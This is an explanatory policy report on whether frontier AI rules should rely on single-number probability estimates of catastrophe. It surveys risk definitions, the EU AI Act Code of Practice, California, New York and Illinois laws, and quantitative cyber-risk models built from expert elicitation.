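# Single-Number Risk Estimates in Frontier AI Regulation: Lessons from Worst-Case Analysis and Emissions Forecasting

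## What is a single-number risk estimate, and what does it leave out?

A single-number risk estimate is one figure for the danger of an activity, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic accident. Statisticians call this a point estimate, meaning a single value for an uncertain quantity, given without a range. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and shipping have long compared such figures with fixed limits. The idea is now part of the debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The possible harms from these models include help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Existing AI rules already base legal duties on numbers, chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model. Some proposals would also require the developer to state the probability of catastrophic harm and keep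 it below a limit.

Governments have mandated formats for assessments before, and their experience can help show whether requiring a single-number risk estimate would improve the assessment behind it. From 1978 to 1986, a US rule required federal agencies to analyse the worst case when they could not obtain key facts. The Clean Air Act still requires regional transport planners to show that forecast emissions stay below a fixed budget. Understanding these rules and the AI proposals requires a few concepts from probability and risk analysis.

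### Risk and its parts

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the list gives a scenario, its likelihood and a measure of the damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this definition ever since, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide the agency published after the Fukushima accident.

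Many people instead define risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence. This product is the expected harm, which is easy to compare with a numerical goal, but it treats very different dangers as equal. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" for risk and preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They also added an entry to their list of scenarios for those that nobody had thought of, so that an analyst would have to assign them a probability too.

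The worst case lies at the far end of such a curve. It is the most severe outcome that could occur, and an analyst can describe it without knowing how likely it is. People often confuse it with an upper bound on a probability, which is a deliberately high figure for how likely the harm could be and does not measure severity.

### Chance in the world and ignorance of its size

Two kinds of uncertainty enter a risk estimate. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world itself, such as the roll of a fair die, which knowing more about dice does not help to predict. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out that more data can sharpen an estimate of the odds but does not remove the variability. Epistemic uncertainty is the assessor's ignorance, and research can reduce it. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it fails in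 a series of trials is a matter of chance, while its underlying failure rate is a fixed quantity that the engineers do not know exactly. They add that classifying an uncertainty as one kind or the other is a modelling decision, so the assessor has to state it.

Most of the uncertainty about a catastrophe from frontier AI probably comes from ignorance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that there are few past incidents to count, that researchers poorly understand why the systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. An honest assessor would therefore express the yearly probability of catastrophe as a probability distribution, a range of possible values with more weight on those that seem more plausible.

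Several figures can summarise that spread. The assessor thinks the true value is equally likely to lie above or below the median. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by plausibility. The assessor is 95% confident that the true value does not exceed the 95th percentile, which often serves as an upper bound. According to NRC training slides, a failure rate "could easily be above or below" the median, while the analyst is "very confident" that it is below the 95th percentile.

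### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Frontier AI policy uses three main kinds of threshold, each based on a different measurement. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. Developers can count these operations and forecast the total before training starts. But the count is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms can put dangerous abilities into smaller models, while some large models are harmless. Both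 the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their voluntary safety frameworks on such thresholds. Ability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but the likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect these outside factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk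 tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They recommend basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable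 to be the only basis for releasing a model.

These rules use numbers both to trigger duties and to estimate risk. The figure of 10^25 operations is a trigger, and the main factual question is whether the developer crossed it. The rule can work without anyone believing that models become dangerous at exactly that point. A statement that a model has a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing a catastrophe each year is an estimate, and its value depends on the evidence and judgement behind it. A risk threshold needs a ceiling, which the regulator can set as precisely as it likes, and an estimate to compare with it, which may be far less precise. Capability thresholds fall between the two, since a test score is a measurement but someone still has to judge whether it shows the dangerous ability.

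A reported probability also means little without a defined scope. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulation per reactor-year, so their ceilings are not directly comparable. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, because the earlier limits added up to 90 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month window would fit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The choice of baseline matters too, because developers increasingly report marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines.

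### One assessment, several answers

Suppose the scope is settled and a rule caps the yearly probability of a defined catastrophe at 2 in 10,000. The assessor's best estimate of this probability has a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. The distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Analysts often use this shape when they are unsure how many times too high or too low their estimate might be. It gives the true value the same chance of being more than ten times the median as of being less than a tenth of it.

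Those two figures determine the rest of the distribution. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(10) / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7 times the median here. The mode, the most likely value, is the median multiplied by exp(−σ²), or about 0.14 times the median.

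| Figure the assessor reports | Yearly probability | Against a ceiling of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.14 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Mean | 2.7 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 10 in 10,000 | Fails |

All four figures describe the same state of knowledge. The assessor is about 69% confident that the true probability is under the ceiling, but whether the model complies depends on which figure the assessor enters on the form. Siu and colleagues use a distribution of the same shape, with values ten times lower, to explain estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged, and they note that its mean is at the 76th percentile.

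The mean is also sensitive to the upper tail of the distribution, which the assessor knows least about. If the median stays at 1 in 10,000 but the 95th percentile rises to 3 in 1,000, the mean rises to about 8.5 in 10,000. If the 95th percentile instead falls to just under 7 in 10,000, the mean falls below the ceiling. A modest change of opinion about the upper tail would turn a failure into a pass, and data on rare events can hardly confirm or refute that opinion.

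Probability theory does allow "the probability" to be read as the mean of the values an assessor considers possible, weighted by their plausibility. If an assessor thinks it equally plausible that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, then the chance of one next year, given everything the assessor knows, is the average of the two, about 5 in 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick make the same argument with a coin of unknown bias, where the probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the distribution over the bias. Someone betting on the coming year should therefore use the mean.

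An assessor still has to choose which number to report, and a regulator has to decide which one to ask for. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a request for a point forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster knows which summary to give or how errors will be scored. The mean is the best answer if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if it grows in proportion to the error. The paper tests this with a simulated asset price and three forecasters. One knew the process behind the price and gave its true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster scored best under squared error, the pessimist scored narrowly best under absolute error, and the optimist scored best under relative error. The distribution was lopsided, like the one in the example,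 so forecasting the mean was the wrong strategy under some of the scoring rules.

Nuclear regulation dealt with this ambiguity by specifying which statistic to use. When the US industry proposed numerical safety goals in 1981, it tied the main limits to mean values and said that more conservative estimates would call for higher limits, according to the NRC's history of the subject. While drafting later guidance, the agency's staff considered testing two values, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but chose the mean alone. In AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, which is a mean. It also acknowledges that a key input for biological risk is still missing, namely experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

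### The case for one number and the case against

The argument for requiring a single figure is mostly practical. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that a qualitative assessment tends to end in adjectives such as "small", and two developers can both call a risk small while meaning different things. A number in common units lets a regulator compare models, and compare cyber risk with biological risk. It also gives an inspector something to enforce. Siu and colleagues defend the mean because it has a clear definition, takes some account of uncertainty, and lets decision-makers compare it with a simple criterion without working through the full analysis. A ceiling set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. If this argument is right, agencies and planners who had to produce a figure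 should have made different decisions because of it, and outsiders should have been able to catch the bad estimates.

The argument against a single number is that it discards the information a decision-maker most needs and hides the choices behind the estimate. Two assessors could both report 2.7 in 10,000, one from decades of failure records and the other from an afternoon of guesswork, and a reader could not tell from the figures which was better supported. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce a risk curve to one number, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. Choosing which number to report also involves a value judgement. Under the standard scoring rule for percentiles, an assessor who reports the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as nineteen times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, while one who reports the median treats them as equally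 bad. A rule that requires "the probability" therefore leaves the decision about how cautious society should be to whoever fills in the form, who may well be the company that wants to release the model. If the objection is right, the record should contain estimates that met the limit on weak evidence, and disputes about method that were really about how much danger to accept.

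## What do frontier AI rules actually require?

Nearly all the numbers in the European Union's and United States' frontier AI rules determine who must comply or how large a harm counts as catastrophic. The EU's Code of Practice commits developers to estimating the probability of harm, but does not specify what form the estimate should take. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but do not mention probability.

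### The EU threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model has systemic risk if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 operations is a proxy for these capabilities and only creates a presumption that a model has them.

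The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice doubted that this stand-in would work for long. In a statement accompanying the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025), they said they had drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore capability-based criteria.

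The European Union partly foresaw this problem, since the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

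The threshold was thus already serving its purpose less well within two years of the Act entering into force. A ceiling on estimated risk would stay useful for longer because it refers directly to the harm, but regulators would find compliance much harder to check.

### Probability and severity in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

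For each systemic risk, a signatory gathers background information, tests the model, and works out how the model could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm under Measure 3.4. The methods must be at least state of the art, but the result may take any adequate form, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and may be expressed in numbers, words or both.

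The Measure gives three examples of a risk estimate. One is a single label such as "moderate" or "critical", and another is a position in a matrix, such as an unlikely event with a high impact. The third, the only fully quantitative one, is a matrix that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

Under Measure 3.4, the assessor described earlier, whose estimate had a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000, could submit the whole distribution, report a range or write "unlikely". The median alone might also pass as an adequate format, since the Measure neither requires nor forbids a point estimate. This flexibility lets a company show its uncertainty, but it also means that two companies with the same beliefs could file estimates that a regulator cannot compare.

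The requirement still improved on what companies did at the time. Developers typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the risk itself, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts.

The Code requires more detail when companies forecast timelines. Under Measure 1.1, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.4 has no matching sentence about the uncertainty of a risk estimate. The Code addresses that uncertainty later, when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

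### Tiers and a safety margin

Measure 4.1 governs that decision. A company must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Other measures, including risk estimates, are optional. The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if it judges that they do.

The Code requires companies to set measurable tiers, but it does not require the risk itself to be measurable. A company could set a tier at a 60% success rate on a series of simulated network attacks without limiting the probability that someone will use the model to shut down a power grid. The company must consider its risk estimate when it decides, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate or what level would be too high.

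The company must also leave a safety margin, which the Code describes by what it has to cover:

- **Changes in the risk itself**, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment.
- **Weaknesses in the assessment**, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record for similar assessments in the past.
- **Failures of safeguards**, for example when users get around them.

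The Code doesn't specify how large this margin must be. If the model in the example above scores 50%, it is ten percentage points below the tier. Whether that is enough depends on how much better the model would do with more attempts, better tools or further training. The company must justify the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A regulator can therefore examine the company's reasoning, but can't reject the margin just by comparing it with a figure in the Code.

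The reference to the accuracy of past assessments could matter because it gives companies a reason to backtest, which means checking earlier risk estimates against what then happened. But they will have very little to check estimates of catastrophic risk against, and a label such as "moderate" is hard to score even when the outcome is known.

Papadatos objects that companies still decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that regulators would find it hard to set standard thresholds for every risk while AI risk management is so immature. It recommends that future rules move towards explicit ceilings, as in aviation.

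### Three state laws with the same figures

The main US duties come from state laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

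All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and count later fine-tuning towards the total. The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's legislature first chose a training cost above $100 million as its test, then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A California Assembly committee once proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for SB 53.

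The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

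This definition uses a number for severity and two adjectives for likelihood. One developer might put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident at 1 in 100, and another at 1 in 100,000. Both have to judge whether their risk is "material", but neither has to write down its estimate.

The laws mainly require disclosure. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They send the state further summaries of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. None of the three statutes specifies which measure of risk these summaries should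 use.

The penalties may even discourage developers from putting figures on risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can enforce a promise to keep a probability below a stated ceiling much more easily than a promise to avoid "significant" risk. This effect is probably weak, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company these duties cover. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they protect statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest estimate that turned out wrong should be safe.

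Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Over time, these reports could supply some of the evidence that risk assessment lacks. They would be more useful for backtesting if developers had to file their probability estimates in advance.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits, with the first due from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Its report covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, where it deviated from them, and how well its internal controls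 work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

This audit will mostly show whether a company followed its own framework. The relevant part of the statute also contains the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have reason to check whether a published assessment is sound. But the Illinois General Assembly set no standard of accuracy for these assessments, and an auditor has little to test when one describes a risk as "low".

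Illinois explicitly requires developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable form, to make claims about models easier to verify. The requirement applies to the file format, so the content could still be a probability, a test score or a paragraph of prose.

| Rule | Compute figure | Revenue figure | Harm figure | Outside checks | Format of risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
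| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None | None | Independent evaluators test models | Any adequate format, in numbers or words |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Developer describes its use of third parties | None prescribed |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Developer describes its use of third parties | None prescribed |
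| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Machine-readable summaries, with no prescribed measure of risk |

### Does SB 53 require measurable risk thresholds?

Some researchers think California already requires more than this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable "catastrophic risk" thresholds that automatically trigger duties to mitigate and disclose. If they were right, California would be close to requiring a numerical ceiling on risk.

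The statute does not support this reading. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these capability thresholds, and the word "measurable" does not appear in the law, although Measure 4.1 of the EU Code applies it to capability tiers. Crossing a threshold has no automatic legal effect. The developer must describe how it applies safeguards based on its assessments and then act accordingly, while its duties to publish arise mainly when it releases a model or changes its framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes SB 53 more accurately as dealing with "dangerous capability thresholds".

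An earlier version of the bill was somewhat stricter. Amendments from a California Assembly committee would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. Even these amendments concerned capabilities, so a developer could have complied without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

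Developers' own thresholds show how much room this leaves. Jackson and colleagues reviewed companies' thresholds for cyber risk and found that they generally lacked explicit probabilities and often relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few contained numbers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, used a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a threshold for models that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed it. All these figures describe what a model can do or how severe the harm would be.

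Companies also base their thresholds on different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, which depends on what a model can do, with Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. To compare these companies' risks, a regulator would first have to convert the thresholds to a common unit, and none of the state laws provides one.

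### The federal framework

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

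Outsiders have no published text to check, so they cannot easily tell what evidence this system requires. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Officials could be asking companies for a probability of catastrophic harm, test results, or neither.

### Proposals to go further

Several proposals would give risk estimates a larger role. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They argue that regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk, since the public bears much of the harm. Because they have doubts about current estimates, they do not call for an immediate law banning any model above a given probability of harm.

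*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes this approach more specific. For misuse, it proposes a common minimum standard based on expected harm per year. To estimate that harm as a single number, an assessor multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. A company could adopt a stricter limit.

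The proposal gives this number a limited role. It describes its values for cyber risk as illustrative assumptions, and its starting estimate of worldwide cyber damage is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It sets no limit for biological weapons, where key evidence is missing, and for models that automate AI research it uses the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm. Even for cyber risk, the calculation would help set capability thresholds and audit requirements but would not determine whether a company may release a model.

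Jackson and colleagues also want quantitative thresholds, but they would build them from probability models that show uncertainty and change as evidence arrives. They criticise current company thresholds partly because a single cut-off treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

The physicist Max Tegmark made the most direct call for a single figure in May 2025, when he told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, should calculate the percentage probability of losing control of it. He named this figure the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. His idea was that similar calculations from several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. The proposal specifies a percentage but not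 how companies should calculate it or how high it may be.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That wait is the main number in the proposal. The mandatory assessments could contain a probability, but they could equally resemble the reports the EU Code already calls for.

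### Where a single number could still enter the rules

Current law on frontier AI therefore mostly does not rely on single-number risk estimates. The EU Code requires signatories to estimate probability and severity but lets them express the result in words. The three state laws do not require a probability. The only fixed numbers in these rules are the compute, revenue and harm figures, and none of them is an estimate of risk. The federal framework remains an exception that outsiders cannot check. Mandatory single-number estimates are so far only a proposal, and many people who favour quantification have reservations about basing decisions on one number alone.

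Regulators could change this by building on the existing rules. The EU Code's drafters recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and further guidance from the AI Office. Either could narrow the range of formats that count as adequate. The New York State Senate text allows the state's new AI office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples concern information about incidents and the transmission of frameworks, so a requirement to report a probability might be open to challenge.

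California's built-in review is narrower. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. It must consider whether developers can know in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria suit a count of training operations much better than an estimated probability of catastrophe.

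## How are risk numbers for AI produced, and how uncertain are they?

A developer required to keep its risk below a ceiling would first need to calculate that risk. The most detailed public attempts deal with cyberattacks, because past crimes provide some data on victims and losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks that AI could assist, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Each model produces an expected annual loss in dollars, with a range around it. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

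### A yearly loss from ransomware

One of the nine models concerns gangs of about ten experienced criminals who attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in a web application, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. The baseline calculation assumes that AI gives attackers no real help and multiplies four factors: the number of gangs, the attacks each gang makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack.

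To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers started from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, and kept the steps this attack requires. They treated preparation as certain to succeed, which left nine uncertain steps. Their best guesses for the chance of completing each step ranged from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data. They made each guess assuming the attacker had completed the previous step, so multiplying all nine gives the chance of completing the whole attack, 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attacks each per year would then succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per success, the loss comes to $102 million a year.

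Some of these inputs rest on thin evidence. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of an estimated 3,000 criminals. The researchers suspected that this figure counted every phishing email or network scan as an attack. Their own three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attacks per gang, and they settled on 200. As a check, they scaled the gangs' ransom income up to all 3,000 criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom part of the estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled cost, and the rest is victims' recovery costs.

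### Asking experts what a test score means

Murray and colleagues next estimated how each factor changes when the gangs have AI. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. No data link scores on either test to the success of real crimes, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. They asked the specialists, for example, how likely a gang would be to break in if its AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Some of the links between the tests and the risk factors were weak. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it includes cryptography, but acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either test.

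Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasoning online and answered again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make per round.

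The experts seem to have found the task hard. One gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert's "plausible range" may therefore be much more cautious than another's, though the correlations don't show who was right.

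Human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario, because the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The AI also assessed the ransomware scenario, and its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times the AI's. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far too low.

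### A 200-fold range

A computer combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of possible losses. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation. The table shows the results for gangs using the best AI of late 2025, based on 100,000 draws from the simulated experts.

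| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total loss per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

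The range in the last row reflects uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Adding the variation between good and bad years would widen it further. The human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. A regulator that asked for the mean would therefore get a figure that the experts thought was probably higher than the true value.

Multiplying the most likely values can be misleading when the inputs are this uncertain. Doing so for the nine steps gives a success rate of about 11%, or 4% if success also requires the victim to pay, while the most likely success rate in the simulation is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues warn that this method is statistically unsound, although they calculate their own baseline of $102 million by simply multiplying best estimates.

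The width of a range can also change the expected loss. In two of the nine models, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean. Someone who saw only the final figures might have concluded that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

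### Updating the estimate

Murray and colleagues store each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool and illustrate it with AI-assisted phishing. They value it because it can combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results and reports of real attacks, and be updated as more evidence arrives.

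Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model helps attackers break in. Attackers succeed 60% of the time with such help and 40% without it, so the overall chance of a break-in is 46%. The model then passes a hacking test that 80% of helpful models and 20% of unhelpful ones would pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is helpful rises to 63%, and the chance of a break-in to 53%. The network carries this change through to the estimate of the final loss, and a reader can see which evidence changed it.

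However, a network can only update the quantities its builders included. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. The ransomware model assumes that attackers are gangs of skilled professionals. If one amateur with AI can do similar work, the number of attackers could grow well beyond the 58 gangs at the top of the range above, and the network would need a new scenario to represent that growth.

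### Working back from harm to a threshold

The risk models so far start with an AI system's abilities and estimate the resulting loss. A regulator would need to work backward from an acceptable loss to the level of ability at which developers must act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries this for cyberattacks, using its formula for the expected harm that AI adds in a year.

The paper divides its estimate of $500 billion in yearly cyber damage among ten types of attack. It estimates how many attacks AI would add to each type and how often they would succeed. For stolen passwords, it starts from 80 million attacks a year and assumes that AI adds 20% more, that 12% of the added attacks succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. That comes to $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten types, the paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from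 April 2026, would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

The paper compares this with a reference level of $1 billion, the harm figure in the state laws. To reach that level, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what the public would have. The paper acknowledges that the units don't match, because the laws count a single incident while its own total consists mostly of small crimes over a year. A developer could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

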